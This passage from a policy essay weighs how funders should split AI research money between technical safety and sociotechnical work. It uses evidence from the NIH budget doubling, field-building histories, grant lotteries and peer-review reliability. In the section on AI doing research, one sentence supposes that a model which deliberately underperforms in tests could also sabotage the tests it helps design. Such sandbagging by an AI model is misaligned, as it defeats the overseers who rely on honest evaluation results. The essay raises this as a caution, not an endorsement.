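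Similarity to the topic mattered much more than the size of the prize. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also tested whether winners did what the NIH wanted, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single round of grants may bring researchers into a field only temporarily.

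Targeted calls may still be worth the money. The scientists still do research with the grants, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that the extra cost may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue these grants tend to be more productive.

The $4m figure probably overstates the cost in AI. A machine-learning researcher who moves from image classifiers to chatbots may need little more than a different model, while a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, samples and staff. The number of safety papers has also grown rapidly, mostly without money from specialist safety funders, which would be surprising if the cost were millions per person. However, some of that growth may be existing work relabelled as safety.

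The finding about closeness seems more likely to apply to AI research. A funder can cheaply recruit a psychologist who studies loneliness and social media to work on companion chatbots, or a labour economist who studies automation to work on AI and jobs. Persuading a specialist in adversarial attacks to run field studies in courts would cost far more and might produce worse studies. A funder that moves money between the two fields should therefore recruit from just outside the field it wants to expand, rather than from the field it is cutting.

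### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's budget from about $14bn to $27bn, then almost froze it. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied what happened to researchers. Adjusted for consumer prices, spending rose 76% in five years, then fell 6.6% between 2004 and 2007. Inflation caused most of that fall, rather than cuts to the cash budget.

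Their figures for the NIH's standard grants to individual researchers show the damage:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Applications from experienced researchers | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate, both groups together | 31% | 30% | 21% |

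By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before its budget doubled, partly because each award had become bigger. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, as researchers who feared for their laboratories sent in more proposals. The share of successful first-time applicants who won with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007, so researchers were spending more of their time rewriting applications.

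Most of the harm fell on young researchers. In one set of figures, the number of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of principal investigators, who lead laboratories, barely changed. Another set in the same study shows a smaller gap, with postdocs up 18% and senior faculty up 13%. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that no more than 20% to 30% of the postdocs of the 2000s could expect academic research jobs. Teitelbaum (2008), in *Structural Disequilibria in Biomedical Research*, describes a loop that makes this worse. Universities use grants to pay students and postdocs, who later apply for grants themselves, so each expansion creates demand for another.

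A formula in Freeman and Van Reenen's study shows why even a budget that stays high can cause trouble:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, it has to recruit about 271 people a year. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to stay at that size, so recruitment falls by almost two-thirds without any cuts. If the field takes ten years to double, it recruits about 175 people a year, and the later fall is 43%.

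Growing a field faster also costs more money. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of growth, so that setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If the cost rises with the square of the number of people added each year, adding 200 people in one year costs twice as much as adding 100 a year for two years.

They found no clear sign that the surge raised scientific output. American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate. But nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and a count of papers doesn't measure quality. The evidence that the surge harmed careers is stronger than the evidence that it produced little science. Jaffe, who strongly supports more money for science, goes further in *Double research funding?* and argues that the surge hurt American life scientists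 on the whole.

For AI, there is a serious argument for growing quickly instead of gradually. If there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for research to matter, results that arrive a year later are worth 20% less, and a funder should tolerate a lot of disruption to get them sooner. But this argument doesn't justify stopping suddenly. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests adding a little to each grant for universities to save and spend on researchers when growth ends. A programme of £20m a year that put aside 5% for five years would have £5m, enough to run at full size for three more months or at half size for six.

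Both fields could lose funding suddenly, for different reasons. American researchers who study discrimination and misinformation already have. Technical safety's growth depends partly on philanthropic money whose value is tied to the share prices of AI companies. A public funder could make either field's funding more stable by committing money for longer than the AI boom is likely to last.

### Building a field on purpose

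Molecular biology is the most admired example of a field that a funder deliberately created. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, thought the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions in biology. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff worked from 1933 to 1951 to find researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuade them to take up biological problems. Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" in 1938, five years into the programme.

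Weaver had a supply of trained scientists to persuade, because the foundation and its sister boards had been paying for fellowships in physics and chemistry since 1919. He also planned for the foundation to leave the field eventually. By the 1950s government and industry were ready to pay for molecular biology on a larger scale, and the foundation moved on to agriculture.

Weaver diversified much less than portfolio theory would recommend. FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* reports that about 80% of the division's budget went into molecular biology for some two decades, even though many key experiments failed or barely worked in the first five years. By 1965 the field had earned 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of them for people the foundation had funded, on average about 20 years earlier. This is an admirer's account, and Weaver may have picked scientists who would have done well anyway.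 It also describes a single successful bet, and a foundation that put 80% of its money into a field that failed would be less likely to attract such an account.

Bioethics grew with much less money. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) estimates that funders spent $10m to $20m on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s and probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. They paid for obvious things such as research centres, workshops, visiting scholars and a library. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years of opening.

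Bioethics could grow that fast because philosophers and theologians already had most of the skills, and because American doctors had largely neglected the subject. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did, and teachers used the textbook bioethicists had written. In Europe, where doctors' organisations had kept control of medical ethics, bioethicists had much less influence.

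Another of Muehlhauser's cases, the economic analysis of law, grew by retraining established professionals. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics courses for judges and legal academics. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one. A funder of sociotechnical research could similarly train judges and regulators who make decisions about AI, without waiting for a new generation of PhDs.

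Two other fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, barely grew. Cryonics freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology aims to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought public support before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then excluded them. According to one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

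Muehlhauser cautions that both fields may instead have stayed small simply because their central ideas don't work. He also chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it was in 2016, and he skimmed many of the sources. Still, the failures fit what Myers found about closeness. A new field needs to recruit from neighbouring fields, which is hard to do while insulting them. Technical safety researchers need machine-learning engineers, sociotechnical researchers need access to models, and some members of each community describe the other's work as a distraction.

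The successes suggest that sociotechnical research could absorb money quickly and grow cheaply where skilled people are nearby and an institution wants answers, as in bioethics. But Muehlhauser warns that the free-market movement's methods may not work for ideas that don't benefit rich backers. Research showing that a popular product harms people has few rich backers, so public money may have to support it for much longer than Rockefeller supported molecular biology.

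### The Resolution grant

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160m to Resolution, a technical alignment research organisation previously called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is a base grant, including a small budget for grants to others, and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

This grant was four times what Coefficient Giving had expected to spend through its whole 2025 call for technical proposals. The money would have paid for about 430 projects at the average size of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety grants. No funder could have reviewed 430 good proposals in the six weeks between the first conversation about this grant and its confirmation. Funders who are short of grant reviewers can still spend a large sum by giving it to one organisation. This matters because a shortage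 of reviewers can limit a field's growth as much as a shortage of researchers.

Resolution still has to find researchers. If each one cost $500,000 a year, a guess that includes computing and support staff, the base grant would pay for 72 of them for three years. That many experienced researchers would be a lot for this field to supply at once.

Making a third of the money conditional is a sensible form of staged funding, because Coefficient Giving can hold it back if recruitment goes badly. But Resolution could meet its hiring goals without the field growing as much, because it offers pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer and could recruit from other safety groups. If it hires 70 people and 50 come from those groups, the field gains 20 researchers and the other groups have 50 vacancies. Recruits from AI companies would be a gain for independent research, but Resolution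 says it won't match the value of their shares. A public funder copying this design should ask where the new staff came from before releasing the conditional money.

Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder so far, so if it changed its mind, Resolution could face the kind of stop that followed the NIH doubling. Resolution plans to find other funders once it has shown results.

The same two-part structure would suit sociotechnical research, but with different conditions. A funder could pay for staff and a pilot immediately, then release the money for the main trial once a company has signed a data agreement and the pilot has shown how fast participants join. The review would then happen before the main trial starts, when stopping wastes little.

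### When AI does much of the research

Resolution plans to spend part of its money on AI that helps do the research. It argues that leading AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers better ways to check the results than experiments aimed at a higher score. If this works, a technical group can grow by buying computing power as well as by hiring.

Studies of people would speed up less, because AI can design a trial and analyse the data but can't make a four-week trial last a day. The table compares two hypothetical projects, assuming AI does its part of the work ten times as fast as people.

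| | Computational study | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can speed up | 9 months | 6 months |
| Work that it can't | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total now | 12 months | 18 months |
| Total with AI | 3.9 months | 12.6 months |
| How much faster | 3.1 times | 1.4 times |

Even with infinitely fast AI, the computational study would take three months and the trial a year.

Whether this should move money towards or away from technical research depends on how much the two fields rely on each other. In the earlier example, technical research is twice as important as sociotechnical research. If AI makes each technical pound go four times as far and the fields are substitutes, technical research's best share of the budget rises from 80% to 94%, because the funder should buy more of what has become cheaper. If the fields are complements, its best share falls from 59% to 41%, because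 technical results are then plentiful and the funder should spend more on the field studies people need to use them.

People who favour technical research can add, as Resolution does, that companies will use the same AI to build more powerful systems, so safety research has to speed up to keep pace. This argument is strong if independent researchers would otherwise fall behind. But companies also have the most computing power and the earliest access to new models, and much of what a public grant buys this year may be far cheaper next year. ARIA cancelled its £18m machine-learning award for much the same reason.

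Automation may also leave supervisors as scarce as before. A computer can check a proof, but a person has to judge whether the theorem describes a danger that matters, and a benchmark score can improve without any gain in safety. Alignment research has an extra problem because the AI assistant is the kind of system being studied. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could do the same when a researcher asks it to design a better test.

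AI would speed up some sociotechnical work as much as technical work. It could help analyse millions of job applications or court records once researchers have permission to use them. Replacing human participants with simulated ones looks much less promising, because simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in Bean and colleagues' study.

The best argument for sociotechnical research here is timing. A funder can get more computing for its money by waiting, but nobody can go back and measure how people worked, or whom they confided in, before they had AI agents. Each month of delay shrinks the comparison group of people who don't yet use them. A long-term survey that begins now would also give later researchers, human or AI, data to analyse.

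## How can a funder tell whether its division of money was right?

A funder can ask whether each project did good work, whether each field improved, or whether another division would have done more good. Specialists can judge a project by reading its results. Judging a field takes longer, because someone has to find out, for example, whether developers have become better at detecting deception and how much of the improvement came from the grants. The division itself is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe what another division would have achieved.

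To judge how it divided its money, a funder needs to compare projects near the funding line in each field, not the average projects. Suppose technical projects score 60 out of 100 for usefulness on average and sociotechnical projects score 50. If the last £5m of technical money went to projects that scored 20, and the best rejected sociotechnical proposals would have scored 40, the funder gave technical research too much despite its higher average. But the funder never sees what the rejected projects would have produced.

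Citation counts are a poor way to answer any of these questions. The number of safety papers at leading conferences grew almost 40-fold in five years, so an older safety paper can now collect many more citations, whether or not anyone learned much from it. A report that leads a regulator to change a test may get no citations. A funder that compared citation totals would tend to reward whichever field publishes more.

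### Measuring both fields in the same form

A fairer approach is to ask the same questions about every project but accept different evidence in each field. A funder could ask whether anyone outside the research team used the result, whether the result held up, and whether it revealed a problem early enough for someone to act.

| | Technical evidence | Sociotechnical evidence | How applicants could game it |
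|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A developer adopts the method | A law, public contract or product changes | Count a mention in a document as use, or pick work that companies wanted anyway |
| Holding up | Another laboratory gets the same result | A new study agrees, or a forecast comes true | Choose easy tests and vague forecasts |
| Early warning | Testers find a failure before release | Researchers measure a harm that nobody had measured | Split one failure into ten, or define harm very broadly |

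Each measure needs some judgement. A funder that measured only adoption would reward work that companies might have paid for. Laws have many causes, and politicians may want one before the research exists, as they did with the American law against genetic discrimination. A funder could reduce both problems by asking applicants to name the intended user and the expected change in advance, then paying an outsider to check after two years and after five. Applicants would respond by promising less, so reviewers would also have to score how ambitious each promise was.

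A funder should apply the same replication test to both fields. SCORE, a seven-year project on the repeatability of social science, found that only about half of the papers it tested held up when new researchers studied the same question with new data, according to the blog post *Score* (2026). A funder can't use this result to favour technical work over sociotechnical research without a comparable figure for technical safety papers. The post also notes that a slightly different method can legitimately give a different result, so a failed replication of a chatbot trial might mean that the original was wrong, or that people respond differently to a newer model.

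### Winners, near-winners and lotteries

Funders can estimate what a grant added by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, as Howell did with energy start-ups. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this method to all applications for the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7m led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies about 14 publications without the grant. This doesn't mean that a biomedical paper costs $1.7m. Their explanation is that funders compete, so many researchers who narrowly lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere and carry on.

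It would be useful for a funder of AI research to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, separately in each field. If rejected alignment researchers usually get money from a company or a foundation, while rejected sociotechnical researchers drop their projects, a public grant adds more in sociotechnical research even if the winners in both fields do equally good work. The funder would learn little about the strongest proposals, which would have been funded wherever the line fell, but that matters less here because moving a few million pounds between the fields mostly affects proposals near the line.

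A lottery makes the comparison cleaner. In 2023 the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another part of UKRI, began funding its best proposals outright and drawing lots among those just below them. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) covers four rounds with about 605 applicants and 110 awards, and finds small effects on who won, often not statistically significant. Luck also narrowed the gap in award rates between white applicants and those of other ethnicities, which was about 9 percentage points but would have been about 12 if the draw had come out nearer the average.

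The UK Metascience Unit, a small government team that studies how to fund science better, has run simulations and trials of such lotteries. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, it concluded that the evidence was too weak to call them a highly effective tool of funding policy. That conclusion concerns lotteries as a way to choose projects, and they can still be a good way to measure the effects of grants, because the losing applicants form a comparison group if somebody keeps track of them.

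Neither method tests a whole division of money. To do that, a funder would have to vary the split. It could run 12 funding calls on different problems, such as cyberattacks and companion chatbots, and randomly give six of them a 70/30 split and six a 40/60 split. But this would give only 12 results to compare, and the calls would affect one another, since a technique developed under one might be useful in others.

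Political decisions sometimes change how money is divided, which lets researchers study the effects without a planned experiment. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres that specialise in particular diseases or parts of the body, and politics makes some grow faster than others. *Public Research Funding and Scientific Productivity* (Sattari and Weinberg, 2018) uses these shifts to study the return on extra money, with data on 137,499 lead researchers over 31 years. Nobody has records on anything like that scale for AI safety. Statistical adjustment is also a poor substitute for an experiment. Researchers at social media companies have billions of data points and can check their answers against real experiments, and they have found that even the latest methods can fail to identify the true causes.

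### What a trial would take

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked through a hypothetical trial in a British programme that funds research on medical treatments. The trial would randomly assign fundable applications to a lottery or the usual committee, then compare the benefit to patients. To have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, it would need 264 funded studies, or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds.

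Collecting the applications would take 7.3 years at 180 a year. The example seems to have four panels handling 60 each, which would make 240 a year and cut the time to five and a half years. The final answer would come in about year 17, after the studies were done and hospitals had adopted the results. Running the trial might cost only £1m or so, because the programme would have awarded the grants anyway.

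A trial of how to divide money between technical and sociotechnical research would have to be larger, because it compares two effects. In each field, reviewers would select proposals of similar quality, and the funder would choose half of them by lottery to receive grants. Three years later, assessors would score what every applicant in the lottery, funded or not, had achieved on the proposed subject, from 0 to 100. The effect of a grant is the winners' average score minus the losers' average score, and the funder would compare this effect between the two fields.

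To have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations, a funder needs about 42/d² proposals in each of the four groups. The table assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each grant costs £200,000.

| Proposals in each group | Grants awarded | Cost of grants | Gap the trial would detect 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | £8m | 29 points |
| 50 | 100 | £20m | 18 points |
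| 263 | 526 | £105m | 8 points |
| 1,051 | 2,102 | £420m | 4 points |

A gap of 8 points would be worth knowing about, but a trial with 20 proposals in each group would detect it only about one time in seven. Nearly one time in five, the field where grants did less good would look better. A small programme that ran this trial once and acted on the result could easily move money to the wrong field.

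Several funders could pool their lotteries, but only if they agreed on the outcome measure before they started. A funder could also study reviews and applicants, which are more plentiful than grants. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a call with 100 applications, three investigators and four reviews per application, and a 10% success rate. That call yields 400 reviews and 300 applicants but only ten awards, so the funder can learn a good deal from it about how reviewers behave but almost nothing about what the money achieved. Some of this research doesn't require a lottery. In a "shadow experiment", the funder awards grants as usual and calculates how a lottery would have distributed them among the same applications.

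Merle Jacob, a professor of research policy who refereed the paper, called such trials "a solution in search of a problem" until funders say what they want to improve. She also points out that funders can choose only among people who apply, a problem that no sample size can fix. A call known to give 80% of its money to technical work will attract few field researchers, and funders may learn little from their proposals about who would apply if the split were equal.

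### Can reviewers choose between the fields?

Since trials are slow, most funders will keep relying on expert reviewers, who disagree a lot. When the Metascience Unit had applicants review one another's proposals, it measured how consistent the scores were on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine.

These figures fit a standard formula for the reliability of an average score:

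R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one reviewer. If r is 0.18, the reliability of the average score is 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.67 with nine. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder can afford the top fifth of proposals, two separate panels of three would agree on about 38% of the winners. Two panels of nine would agree on about 56%, and two lotteries would agree on 20%.

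So a funder could use more reviewers, if it can find them. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* notes that finding nine reviewers per proposal would be hard when peer review is already struggling. Having applicants do the reviewing makes it easier to find enough. It also cut about three months from the process in the unit's trial, and the government will extend it to all of UKRI's research councils, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

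But adding reviewers only cancels out errors that differ between reviewers. If nine computer scientists all undervalue interviews, their average score for an interview study will be consistently too low. A joint call reviewed by its own applicants could make this worse. If 80 applicants were technical and 20 were sociotechnical, four-fifths of the reviewers would be technical unless the funder balanced them.

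A funder can't reliably compare scores from separate panels, because disciplines differ in how generously they mark. Research by Alex James and colleagues, in eLife's *Meta-Research* collection, found that both men and women get lower research evaluations and have lower funding success rates in disciplines with a higher proportion of women. If that also holds for AI research, a funder that ranked everyone on one list would probably penalise psychology and sociology relative to computer science, whatever the quality of the proposals.

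A better procedure is to have each field's specialists rank its own proposals, then ask a mixed group to compare only the few just above and below each field's funding line, since that comparison shows whether money should move between the fields. The group should include people who would use the results, such as a regulator and someone who tests models before release. It would still have to make a value judgement, but it could do so openly and about ten or so real projects.

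AI reviewers could assess proposals consistently at low cost, but a model that copies past decisions would also copy past preferences for some fields over others. Applicants may also object to AI review. CRANE, a network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half of the proposals to a cybersecurity call, then promised to reassess them all after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

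### Comparing research with need

Health researchers can also examine a division of money by comparing the amount of research on each disease with the harm the disease does. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues (2020) used this kind of comparison to ask why research neglects some of the world's health needs, and considered geography, industry and publication incentives as possible reasons.

The usual measure of harm from disease is the disability-adjusted life year, which is one lost year of healthy life. Dying at 40 instead of 80 counts as 40 lost years, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. If a disease causes 10% of all lost years but gets 2% of the research, it may be neglected.

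A disease may also have no promising leads, or a cure that patients can't afford. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that money should move.

An equivalent for AI would need a record of harms with a sensible baseline. A hundred reports of chatbot users in crisis mean little unless someone knows how many people use the chatbot and how many of them would have had a crisis anyway. The equivalent would also need a common unit for very different harms. Health measures wouldn't be enough, because they don't cover being unfairly rejected for a job. Finally, someone would have to sort research by the harm it addresses, including work that doesn't appear as conference papers.

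Harms that haven't happened yet are the biggest obstacle to judging the division. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's present harms are as bad as 5,000 deaths a year and that a possible catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it adds 100,000 expected deaths a year, or 95% of the total burden. If the chance is one in a million, it adds 100, or 2%. Serious people hold views at least that far apart, so a funder can't use the comparison to settle how much to spend on catastrophes.

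Comparing research with need could still help a funder make smaller decisions. The funder could compare present harms with each other, since these can be recorded, and separately compare catastrophic risks, using forecasts from people whose shorter-term predictions it has checked. This might show, for example, that companion chatbots get much less research than hiring algorithms relative to the harm they do.

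### Releasing money in stages

A funder that can't know the right division in advance can release money in stages instead of committing everything to its first guess. UKRI is funding two new AI laboratories this way, led by University College London and Oxford, although their purpose is to develop new kinds of AI rather than to make AI safe or study its effects on society. In June 2026 UKRI announced up to £60m for the two laboratories. Each gets about £8m at first, and UKRI will release the rest, up to £44m, only after an assessment scheduled for autumn 2026.

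These terms come from the engineering council's (EPSRC's) original call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, which was for a single laboratory costing up to £40m, so some may have changed. The call describes an 18-month research grant starting in May 2026 and a longer grant for training at least ten doctoral students. After about six months, the laboratory would submit a full proposal for five more years, and a panel of experts would interview its leaders. EPSRC aimed to decide by the start of February 2027. UKRI doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

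The design sensibly leaves a laboratory that fails the review about nine months of research money to wind down, and continues its students' funding. But the review comes too soon to measure results. After six months, a new laboratory can show whom it has hired and what it plans to do, and UKRI says only that it wants to see early progress and robust plans. The panel will therefore be judging a second proposal, with most of the usual unreliability of peer review. Officials may also find it hard to close a laboratory that ministers have just launched.

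A funder would learn more from staging about its division between fields if it initially left some of the money unassigned to either field. With £100m, it could commit £40m to each field and hold back £20m for three years. By then it would know how many good proposals each field had turned away, how many rejected applicants had found other money, and whether the intended users had used any early results. It could then give the £20m to the field where extra money seemed likely to do more good.

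Researchers in each field would try to make it look short of money, such as by encouraging weak applications to lower its success rate, so the funder should measure the shortage only by rejected proposals that specialists rated fundable. It should also avoid judging the fields by finished results after three years, because computational studies would nearly always look better.

### What the Metascience Unit is studying

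The Metascience Unit is the best-placed body in Britain to do this kind of work, because it sits inside both UKRI and the government's science department and can run experiments on real grants. It has £49m for 2026 to 2030 and is focusing on how AI is changing science until 2028, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. It plans to test AI as a reviewer of grants and whole portfolios, and to develop measures of research quality that go beyond citations.

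Some of its earlier grants bear on these problems. UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025) lists a project by Michael Thelwall at Sheffield on whether language models can reliably score academic work. Another, led by Jack Blumenau at University College London, examines the reliability of the hundreds of impact evaluations that British government departments carry out or commission each year. A funder planning to evaluate its own division of money would want to know how reliable such evaluations are.

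But the unit studies the use of AI in research, not research on AI's dangers and effects. UKRI's *Metascience research grants* excludes general proposals on AI safety, security, ethics and society from the second round, which closed in April 2026, on the grounds that other UKRI programmes cover them much more fully. Those programmes fund the research itself, and it isn't clear that anyone at UKRI is responsible for comparing what the different kinds of research achieve.

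Grants in that round could cover projects costing up to £250,000, with UKRI paying 80%. For a similar sum, a small team could probably follow a few dozen winners and near-winners from each field for two years and record who found other funding. The sample would be far too small to show which field produces more useful research, but it could reveal a large difference in additionality, such as 80% of rejected technical projects going ahead anyway compared with 30% of rejected sociotechnical ones.
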